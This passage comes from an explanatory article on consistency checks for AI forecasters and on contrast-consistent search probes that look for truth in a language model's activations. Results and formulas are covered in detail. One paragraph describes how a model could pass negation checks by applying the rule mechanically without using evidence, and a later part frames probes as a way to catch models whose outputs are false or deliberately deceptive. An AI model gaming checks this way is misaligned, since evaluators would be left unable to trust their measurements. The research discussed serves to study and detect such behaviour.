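$$v = \frac{|F(A) + F(\neg A) - 1|}{\sqrt{F(A)(1-F(A)) + F(\neg A)(1-F(\neg A))}}.$$

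A score above 0.129 counts as a violation. This imaginary forecaster would exceed that threshold by chance only about 1% of the time. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 score about 0.29.

### Are more consistent forecasters more accurate?

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known answers that the models had not seen during training. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 from a larger set they generated from news articles with a language model. All of these questions resolved between May and August 2024.

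GPT-4o then wrote negations, paraphrases and combinations of these questions. For rules that link separate events, it also rated how sensible each combination was, to avoid questions like whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production. Another check discarded sets of questions that lacked the intended logical relationship. The researchers asked the forecaster each remaining question separately.

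They then compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Across all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 or 0.85 on the questions from forecasting sites, depending on the metric, and 0.49 or 0.66 on the news questions. For the conditional probability rule, $F(A) \times F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B)$, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. The correlations for the negation rule were lower, at 0.60 and 0.67 on the site questions, and were negative on the news questions, at −0.36 and −0.13.

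Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the pattern. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on a general knowledge test, and found correlations of 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Consistency predicted accuracy somewhat better than general knowledge did. However, they had at most about 14 forecasters, many of which used the same models with different instructions, and they calculated 40 correlations for individual rules, so some of the highest may be due to chance. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they don't show which of a forecaster's answers to trust.

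Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Researchers can already use the checks to rank forecasters by consistency, and once the questions resolve, they can see whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate.

### Removing the contradictions

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that asks a model related questions and replaces its answer with the price the arbitraging trader would set. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini for up to four rounds. The table gives results on the news questions after the fourth round, with consistency failures measured by the arbitrage metric.

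| Rule enforced | Negation failures | Conditional probability failures | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 44% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 87% | 0.173 |

The expected evidence rule requires the probability of $A$ to equal the average of its probabilities given $B$ and given not-$B$, weighted by the probabilities of $B$ and not-$B$. Enforcing this rule or the paraphrase rule made the forecasts slightly more accurate, but enforcing the negation rule made them less accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on rules it doesn't enforce.

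This does not conflict with the proof that some coherent forecast always beats an incoherent one, because that proof concerns the total error on all the linked claims, while the Brier scores here cover only the original questions. If a model is worse at answering negated questions, combining its answers to a question and its negation can make a good forecast worse.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, since a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it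 worse. We can't tell from the forecasts alone which case we are in.

### How consistent are current forecasters?

Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions about future events. GPT-5.1 could search the news. Another model wrote related questions, and GPT-5.1 answered each one separately.

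Its answers were still inconsistent. The mean squared error on negation was 0.047, which means the probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For sets of three or more outcomes where exactly one must happen, the typical gap was about 47 points. These figures give extra weight to large errors, so the median gap may be smaller.

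*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) is more favourable, describing logical consistency as "largely mature" for most models when they deal with mutually exclusive or nested outcomes. The two results may be compatible, because a model can handle rival outcomes correctly when their relationship is obvious and still give inconsistent numbers when it researches each outcome in a separate conversation.

AI forecasters have nearly caught up with the best people. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that they would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten of these professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically significant. Four of the ten still ranked above every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

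An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also describes a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggesting that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, changed his mind about the technology within a year. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that AI agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%".

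GPT-5.1's answers often failed to do so, but the best AI forecasters, which are specialised systems built by start-ups, may be more consistent. AI systems still seem weak on conditional questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on them, and experts there thought that the systems still trailed top superforecasters. This matters for consistency checks because the conditional probability rule best predicted accuracy in Paleka and colleagues' experiments.

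### Asking the same question again

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model one question several times. If it names different years for the same event, at least one answer is wrong. Comparing the wording doesn't work, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are different texts with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy* solves this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

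$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

Suppose we ask a model ten times when a bridge opened. If all ten answers mean 1932, the semantic entropy is 0. If five mean 1932, three mean 1935 and two mean 1941, it is about 1.03. If all ten differ, it is about 2.30. A high value suggests the model is guessing, so it is useful for detecting invented facts.

However, it misses errors that the model makes every time. If all ten answers give the same wrong date, the entropy is 0, the same as if they all gave the correct date.

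Many inconsistencies persist in this way when a question is repeated. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases. Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1 on each question, which would have removed most of the inconsistency if it had been random, but violations of the rules for negations and mutually exclusive outcomes fell by only 42%. Related questions can expose some of these repeated errors, but not if the model works out everything else from the wrong opening date, because its answers about the bridge's age will all agree.

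### What a clean pass leaves open

Random tests can miss a rare error. Leela's evaluations differed by more than 0.5 on about one forced move in 10,000, so a tester who tried 300 forced moves would have a 97% chance of finding no such gap. If 300 random tests find no violations, we can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 1%. This 1% bound applies only to the kinds of questions and rules the tester sampled. A targeted search like the genetic algorithm gives stronger evidence, but it can also miss errors.

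The checks also assume that a prediction does not affect the outcome. If savers trust a model that gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the prediction had been 5%, the bank might have survived. Fluri and colleagues point out that several predictions can each be accurate in such a case, and their checks do not account for this.

Even perfect consistency doesn't guarantee better answers. Yuan and colleagues had a language model revise GPT-5.1's forecasts without training it for the task. The revisions removed every inconsistency they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trained a model on past outcomes and let it read GPT-5.1's reasoning, left some inconsistencies but improved the Brier score by 9%.

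A model can also pass a check by applying the check's rule directly. For example, it could rewrite each question in a standard positive form, choose an arbitrary probability based on that wording, and subtract it from 1 whenever the original question was negative. Its answers would pass every negation test without using any evidence about the events. Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model to score well on their metrics could have a similar effect. A later section covers what happens when developers reward consistency.

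They suggest using an adversary, a second AI system that invents checks it expects the model to fail. Testers can also keep some rules secret. When ArbitrageForecaster enforced only negation, failures of that rule fell from 43% to 9%, but failures of the conditional probability rule rose from 88% to 96%. A tester who had kept the conditional probability rule secret would have seen this increase. Secret rules remain useful only while developers don't use the results to choose between versions of a model, because repeated selection favours versions that pass those checks. And a model whose mistakes all fit together could pass checks nobody has used before.

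## How does contrast-consistent search look for truth inside a model?

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, applies the negation rule to a model's activations instead of its answers. Burns and colleagues hoped it would find latent knowledge even where the model's output is false. CCS leaves the language model unchanged. Its probe gives each text a score, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true.

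### Contrast pairs and activations

The researchers first write out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", to make a contrast pair. One of the two texts must be right, and nobody needs to know which. Other opposite answers also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the tone of a film review.

They then run both texts through the model and record its activations at the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). A model processes text in a series of layers, each computing new activations from the previous layer's. Burns and colleagues usually used activations from the last layer. The activations for each text form one list of numbers, often more than a thousand long.

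The two lists in a pair differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the final word could give every "Yes" text a 1 and every "No" text a 0. Its scores would be opposite and confident, but it would give the same answer to every question.

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations. They do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation is 10 higher in texts ending in "Yes", and being true adds 1 to it while being false subtracts 1.

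| Text | Activation | Group average | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Are cats mammals? No | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the subtraction, the activation mostly shows how the text ends. Afterwards, it is positive for the true texts and negative for the false ones.

This works well here because half the correct answers are "yes". If nine out of ten were "yes", the averages would be 10.8 and −0.8, and the adjusted activations for those nine questions would be only 0.2 and −0.2. If every answer were "yes", all the adjusted activations would be 0, and the subtraction would remove the information about truth as well as the information about the final word.

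Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing examples so that each dataset had equal numbers of both answers. This requires knowing the answers, so it can't be done for questions that nobody can answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can do worse without this balance, and questions whether the method is truly unsupervised.

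The probe is linear. It adds a constant $b$ to the weighted total of the adjusted activations and turns the result into a score with a sigmoid function:

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}(x)$ is the list of adjusted activations for text $x$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 2.2 gives about 0.9, and −2.2 gives about 0.1. If we think of each list of activations as a point in space, the weights define a *direction*, and texts further along that direction get higher scores.

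### The two-part loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the probe is doing. If $p^+$ is the score for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ is the score for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

$$L = \underbrace{(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is 0 when the two scores add up to 1, and the confidence term is 0 when the lower score is 0.

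| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Consistency | Confidence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every text a score of 0.5 if the confidence term were missing, or a score of 0 if the consistency term were missing. With both terms, a probe that gives every text the same score has a loss of at least 0.20. Burns and colleagues also see the confidence term as a second rule of logic, that every statement is either true or false.

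They train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the version with the lowest average loss. To answer a question, they average the score for "yes" with one minus the score for "no":

$$\tilde{p} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right).$$

If the "Yes" text scores 0.9 and the "No" text scores 0.2, the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85, so the answer is "yes". This average is above 0.5 whenever the "Yes" text scores higher than the "No" text. A probe can therefore give the right answer even when its scores are very inconsistent. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have a loss of 1.13 but still produce a "yes".

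### Which end means "true"?

A probe that gives high scores to false texts does just as well as one that gives them to true texts, because scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same loss as scores of 0.1 and 0.9. CCS can therefore sort questions into two groups, but its loss doesn't show which group has the answer "yes".

Burns and colleagues dealt with this by calculating the accuracy both ways round on each test set and reporting the higher figure. This uses the correct answers, though only to make a single choice between two options. It also means no probe can score below 50%. A probe that is right 25% of the time counts as 75% accurate, so comparing CCS with a coin toss makes it look better than it should.

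In practice, a few known answers would usually be enough to tell which end of the probe's scale means "true". If a probe sorts 71% of questions correctly, checking it on nine random questions and going with the majority would identify the correct end about 91% of the time. But if people can answer only the easy questions, they have to assume that the same end means "true" on the hard ones.

Logic offers another way to choose which end of the probe's scale means "true". Suppose a probe gives a high score to "cats are mammals" and a low score to "22 + 59 = 237". If the probe sorts these claims correctly, one of them is false, so "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must also be false. The "false" end of the scale is the end where this combined claim falls. Burns and colleagues suggested using conjunctions this way, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used them to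 make CCS fully unsupervised.

However, this requires a probe that works on compound sentences. *CCS on Compound Sentences* reports roughly 500 evaluations of such probes. In Meta's Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa. There was some transfer in the newer Llama 3 70B.

### The original results

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews, identifying the topic of an article, choosing a plausible ending for a story and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used about nine wordings for each task. They took 1,000 examples from most datasets, fitted the probe on 60% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

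They compared CCS with *zero-shot* answers, which the model gives when asked directly, without being shown any solved examples. Models are often biased towards one answer, so they calibrated the zero-shot answers to make each one come up half the time. They also trained a probe with the correct labels, as a rough upper limit on CCS's accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy of each method, including a simpler variant of CCS based on principal component analysis.

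| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Principal component variant | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Its zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 77.6% for CCS.

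CCS beat zero-shot answers by 4 percentage points on average, but much of this came from T5. Across the other four models in the table, the average gain was less than 2 points. CCS also fell 12.5 points short of the probe trained with labels, so the activations contained information about the answers that CCS didn't recover. But its accuracy varied less with wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across different wordings, about half that of zero-shot answers.

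Byun and Baker, in *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, found larger gains on a version of RoBERTa when they tested only reviews. CCS reached 87.5% on film reviews and 88.9% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 83.5% and 79.4% for zero-shot answers. They also used the gap between a pair's two scores to decide which answers to trust. When they accepted only film-review answers with a large gap, they could keep 29% of them at 99% accuracy, while the best filter based on the model's own outputs kept 8%. However, they needed labels to find the right cut-off, and the scores were not reliable as probabilities for individual answers.

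Burns and colleagues also tested whether a probe fitted to one task worked on others. A probe fitted to Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.8% on other datasets, slightly higher than when they fitted and tested probes on the same dataset. This suggests that CCS found a feature shared across datasets rather than just a quirk of each one. It doesn't show that this feature was truth, since the answers people usually give would also be correct on most of these tasks.

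### Misleading prompts

If CCS finds information inside a model that doesn't appear in the model's output, it should keep working when the output gets worse. Burns and colleagues tried to make the output worse by placing several wrongly answered questions before each test question, since a model trained to continue text might imitate the mistakes.

Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

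This seems to show that UnifiedQA's activations contained the right answers even when it gave wrong ones. But Burns and colleagues note that the model behaved similarly when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the errors. The result also depended on which activations they used. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS stayed accurate with the encoder's activations, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with the decoder's.

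A confusing prompt is a much weaker test of CCS than a model that lies deliberately. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on such a model because they knew of no suitable experiment at the time.

### How much do the contrast pairs do by themselves?

The principal component variant does nearly as well as CCS without using the CCS loss. For each contrast pair, it subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations. It then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, the top principal component, and splits the questions into two groups by the sign of each question's difference along that direction.

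*Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) argues from this that the contrast pairs account for most of the accuracy of CCS. Using slightly lower figures than those in the table, Emmons calculates that this variant achieves 97% of the accuracy of CCS, and that another simple method achieves 98%. The two texts in a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false. Subtracting the averages removes the effect of the final word, and truth is then often the biggest remaining difference.

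He compares this with 2016 work on words by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son" and found that the differences within pairs mostly lay along one direction, which corresponded to gender. The researchers had in effect chosen that feature by choosing the pairs.

But the simpler method also rewards consistency. Let $x$ and $y$ be the positions of the two texts along some direction, before the sigmoid. Since both have an average of zero, the spread of the differences is

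$$E[(x - y)^2] = \underbrace{E[x^2] + E[y^2]}_{\text{confidence}} \; \underbrace{- \, 2E[xy]}_{\text{consistency}}.$$

The first part is large when the texts lie far from zero, and the second is large when they lie on opposite sides of it. Emmons credits this breakdown to Nora Belrose. EleutherAI, an AI research group, likewise explains that the principal component method implies consistency under negation. The method doesn't determine which end means "true", and EleutherAI describes using labels to choose.

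In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately. They used Llama-2-7b and trained probes from 30 random starting points on each dataset. The table gives average accuracy on the five datasets where CCS worked well.

| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
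| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term made little difference on four of the five datasets, but removing the confidence term led to low accuracy on all five. Accuracy stayed low when Schouten and Bloem tried two other ways of stopping the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, so that was not the only reason it failed.

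A direction can satisfy the consistency rule because the texts vary little along it. All the texts then lie close to zero, so their scores are close to 0.5 and the two scores in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with more variation, and in a well-made set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of these directions.

Consistency still matters when something else varies more than truth does. Suppose the two texts in a pair lie at 3 and 1 along one direction, and at 1 and −1 along another. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the principal component method treats the two directions alike. However, the texts fall on opposite sides of zero only along the second direction. Schouten and Bloem therefore propose dropping the first part of the formula and maximising $-2E[xy]$, which is −6 for the first direction and 2 for the second.

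Their method did about as well as CCS, and it calculates the best direction exactly, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. It beat the principal component method when they used the activations at the full stop after the answer. It scored at least 93% there on number comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, while the principal component method scored between 51% and 56%. Contrast pairs alone were enough at the answer token, but not at the full stop.

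*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) proposes a different loss and reports tentative evidence that it beats CCS on test accuracy.

### Other directions that do as well

Burns and colleagues expected few features besides truth to behave consistently under negation. Follow-up work by Roger (2023), which Byun and Baker summarise, found that CCS picks one of many directions with similar accuracy. After fitting a probe, Roger fitted another whose direction was at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for example, it fell from 92% to 91% after the first round.

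Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because each probe was scored with its answers either as given or flipped, whichever was more accurate. That makes 75% a more informative baseline than 50%. CCS still scored higher, and one of the original researchers replied that going from 75% to 95% would remove four-fifths of the errors.

If all 20 directions sort questions the same way, it doesn't matter which one a developer uses. But they might agree on test questions and disagree on questions that nobody can check, and the loss doesn't show which one to trust.

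Roger also found weak results on GPT-J, the only one of the original six models that, like GPT, just predicts the next token. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate when it used GPT-J's last layer, but did not affect a probe trained with labels. CCS did better with activations from eight layers earlier, possibly because the last layer of such a model mainly holds information for predicting the next token, which may have little to do with whether the previous sentence was true.

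Schouten and Bloem show that CCS can work on this kind of model. They used it on the sixteenth layer of Llama-2-7b, which also predicts the next token, but it worked reliably only on the easier datasets. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its average accuracy was 54%. On another such test, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random starting point.

They worked out what had gone wrong on COPA, a test of common sense about causes and effects. One item begins "A man cut in front of me in the long line" and offers "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" as possible results. Confronting him is more plausible but less pleasant. Another item begins with a host serving dinner, with a choice between gracious guests and hungry ones. Gracious guests are both the more plausible answer and the more pleasant one.

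The direction that their method ranked first on COPA separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. Since one option is often pleasant and the other unpleasant, this feature satisfies the negation rule just as well as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss, as the next section explains.

The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes. The model therefore contained some information about the answers, but Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to tell that it lay in the second direction rather than the first.

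Their method gives some warning of this problem without using labels. It assigns each direction an eigenvalue, a number that measures how strongly the direction separates the contrast pairs. On Amazon reviews, one direction stood out clearly. On COPA, two did, and on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, the values were generally more evenly spread. A single direction that stands out suggests that the pairs differ in only one main way, but it doesn't show that the difference is truth.

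### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, also found that contrast-consistent search (CCS) failed to learn truth in several experiments. Schouten and Bloem suggest this may be because CCS learned another feature instead.

Negated sentences show how such a mistake could happen. The table compares four statements about Paris.

| Statement | Is the statement true? | Is the claim without "not" true? |
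|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe trained on pairs like the first two statements, which differ only in the country, could learn whether the statement is true or whether the city and country belong together. Both features have opposite values within each pair, so both satisfy the loss. But a probe that learned the second feature would be wrong on every sentence with "not".

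Schouten and Bloem tested Llama-2-7b on true and false statements about cities, each with and without "not". They found three directions in the model's activations, at right angles to one another. The first separates true statements from false ones, the second depends on whether the claim would be true without "not", and the third depends on whether the sentence contains "not". Bürger and colleagues had earlier found that truth and negation share a small subspace of the activations.

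A different choice of pairs can exclude the wrong feature. If each pair consists of a statement and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the city and country belong together in both halves or in neither. A probe that detects this would give both halves similar scores and have a high loss. Subtracting each group's average also removes the overall effect of the word "not". But the choice of pairs can only be used to exclude wrong features that the person designing them thinks of in advance.

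### Harmful and safe statements

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They tested whether its scores stay consistent when a statement is replaced by its opposite. Each test pairs a safe statement, such as "Feminists advocate equality", with a harmful one that contradicts it. They add "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, which gives the probe four texts to score.

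Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the same for the harmful statement. The *contradiction index* is

$$CI = s^+h^+ + s^-h^-.$$

It is high when the probe scores suggest that both statements are true or that both are false. *Polar consistency* checks whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right] \times \text{sign}(s^+ - h^+) \times \text{sign}(h^- - s^-).$$

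This measure is close to 0 when the scores match as they should, and negative when the "Yes" texts favour one statement and the "No" texts favour the other. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate both measures with invented scores.

| Pattern | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe statement true | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Harmful statement true | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
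| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear pattern | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The first two rows have almost the same results, so neither measure shows whether a model favours the safe statement or the harmful one. CCS has the same problem when choosing the "true" end. A low contradiction index is also not enough by itself, since the scores with no clear pattern have the lowest one in the table.

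CCS separated safe and harmful statements better in larger models. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, it reached 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers tested, compared with 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. Models further trained to follow instructions or detect harmful text also tended to have higher accuracy and fewer contradictions.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching from direct negations to a mixed set that included looser contrasts changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The comparison covered only cases where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, and the researchers needed labels to measure that accuracy.

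The control suggests that the probes respond to the meaning of "not" rather than to sentence structure alone. But they could do so without detecting truth. Adding "Yes" to a harmful statement expresses approval, and adding "No" expresses disapproval. A probe that detected whether the attitude expressed is socially acceptable would also give opposite scores to the two halves of each pair.

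## Can a coherent falsehood satisfy the same constraints?

A probe can satisfy the negation rule by detecting pleasantness or social approval instead of truth. Bertrand Russell raised the general problem in 1907, when he attacked the idea that truth consists in coherence. He argued that someone could construct a coherent set of false propositions, including one that William Stubbs, a respectable Anglican bishop, was hanged for murder. In *What Is Truth?*, Russell also imagines a novelist who invents a past that never happened but fits everything we know.

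Russell was attacking the British idealists. Candlish and Damnjanovic argue in *The Coherence Theory of Truth: Russell's Worst Invention?* that the idealists never held the theory he refuted, because they thought a judgment could be true only by being identical with reality. Russell's objection still matters to anyone who treats coherence as evidence of truth, because a false story can be as coherent as the facts.

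Requiring coherence as well as consistency rules out some sets of statements, but a coherent set can still be false. "Joan is sitting", "2 + 2 = 4" and "tomorrow is Wednesday" are consistent but unrelated, so they are not coherent as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* defines the term. A good detective story is coherent even though it is fictional, because the motive, the weapon and the confession all support one another. Preferring the largest or simplest set of statements may not single out one set either, because two rival sets could be equally large or equally simple, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

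### How coherentists replied

One reply is that only sets of beliefs that people actually hold should count. Nobody believes the story in which Stubbs was hanged, so its coherence doesn't matter. Ralph Walker objected in 1989 that an invented set can include claims about what people believe, such as "people believe that Stubbs was hanged". To exclude that set, a coherentist seems to need a fact about what people really believe, rather than just another belief. This is awkward for someone who thinks truth is nothing but coherence, though some coherentists deny that it refutes them. Someone who uses coherence only as evidence can accept such a fact.

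BonJour's 1985 theory of justification also required input from the world. He called beliefs that occur to us without being inferred from others *cognitively spontaneous*. For example, someone looks at a desk and finds herself believing that there is a red book on it. Under the *Observation Requirement*, a justified system of beliefs must contain spontaneous beliefs that are likely to be true according to the system itself. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, quotes BonJour's explanation that such beliefs have causes outside the system but get their justification from within it. The belief about the red book is justified by other beliefs, such as that eyesight is reliable for nearby objects in good light.

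BonJour expected an invented story to become incoherent once someone believed it. Someone who held that the room is empty, for example, would keep having spontaneous beliefs about a desk in it. He therefore required that someone actually hold the system and that it stay coherent over the long run. According to Hauptli's notes, BonJour thought these requirements reduced the objection from indefinitely many rival systems to the bare possibility of two or perhaps more.

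BonJour later gave up this defence. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he concedes that an invented system can also include the claim that it contains reliable spontaneous beliefs. To rule out such a system, we would have to check which beliefs really occur, but a strict coherentist can appeal only to further beliefs. Haack (1997), in *Reply to BonJour*, finds two readings of his requirement that a system have input. If the system needs only *beliefs* about having input, a fiction can meet the requirement. If it needs real input, justification no longer depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, so the theory is not purely coherentist.

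A method that checks only whether a language model's answers fit together would accept a set of false answers supported by invented observations. To exclude such sets, the method also needs some connection to the world.

The training text is the main candidate for input from outside the model. A base model learns by predicting text, so text written by people who witnessed events affects what it later represents. The model's activations depend on that training, and a probe can't change them. A model can also get outside input by searching the news or running code, and a developer can supply a few known answers.

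Training text is a less direct source of information about the world than eyesight. It includes accurate reports, novels, propaganda and common mistakes, and a model needs to represent all of these to predict text well. Training text may therefore favour a true account over a newly invented one, but it does less to separate the truth from a falsehood that many people have written down.

### A perfect probe for any feature

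Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave Russell's objection an exact form for CCS in 2023. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q$. It doesn't need to have anything to do with the answer. Now consider a probe that scores the "Yes" and "No" texts for each question as

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

Putting these scores into the CCS loss gives

$$\big(h(q) + 1 - h(q) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\big)^2 = 0 + 0.$$

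The second term is zero because $h(q)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two scores is always 0. No probe can have a lower loss. The probe's answer to each question is $h(q)$.

For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question contains the letter "z" and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | No | Yes |
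| Do zebras lay eggs? | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is Zurich in Switzerland? | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Is Paris in Japan? | 0 | 1 | No | No |

Every pair has a loss of zero, but half the answers are wrong. Swapping the two ends of the scale wouldn't help, because the other half would then be wrong.

A trained probe never has a loss of exactly zero, since its scores always lie strictly between 0 and 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about imperfect probes. They first corrected a quirk in the CCS loss, whose confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1. Their version treats both alike:

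$$L_{\text{conf}} = \min\left(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1 - p^+,\; 1 - p^-\right)^2.$$

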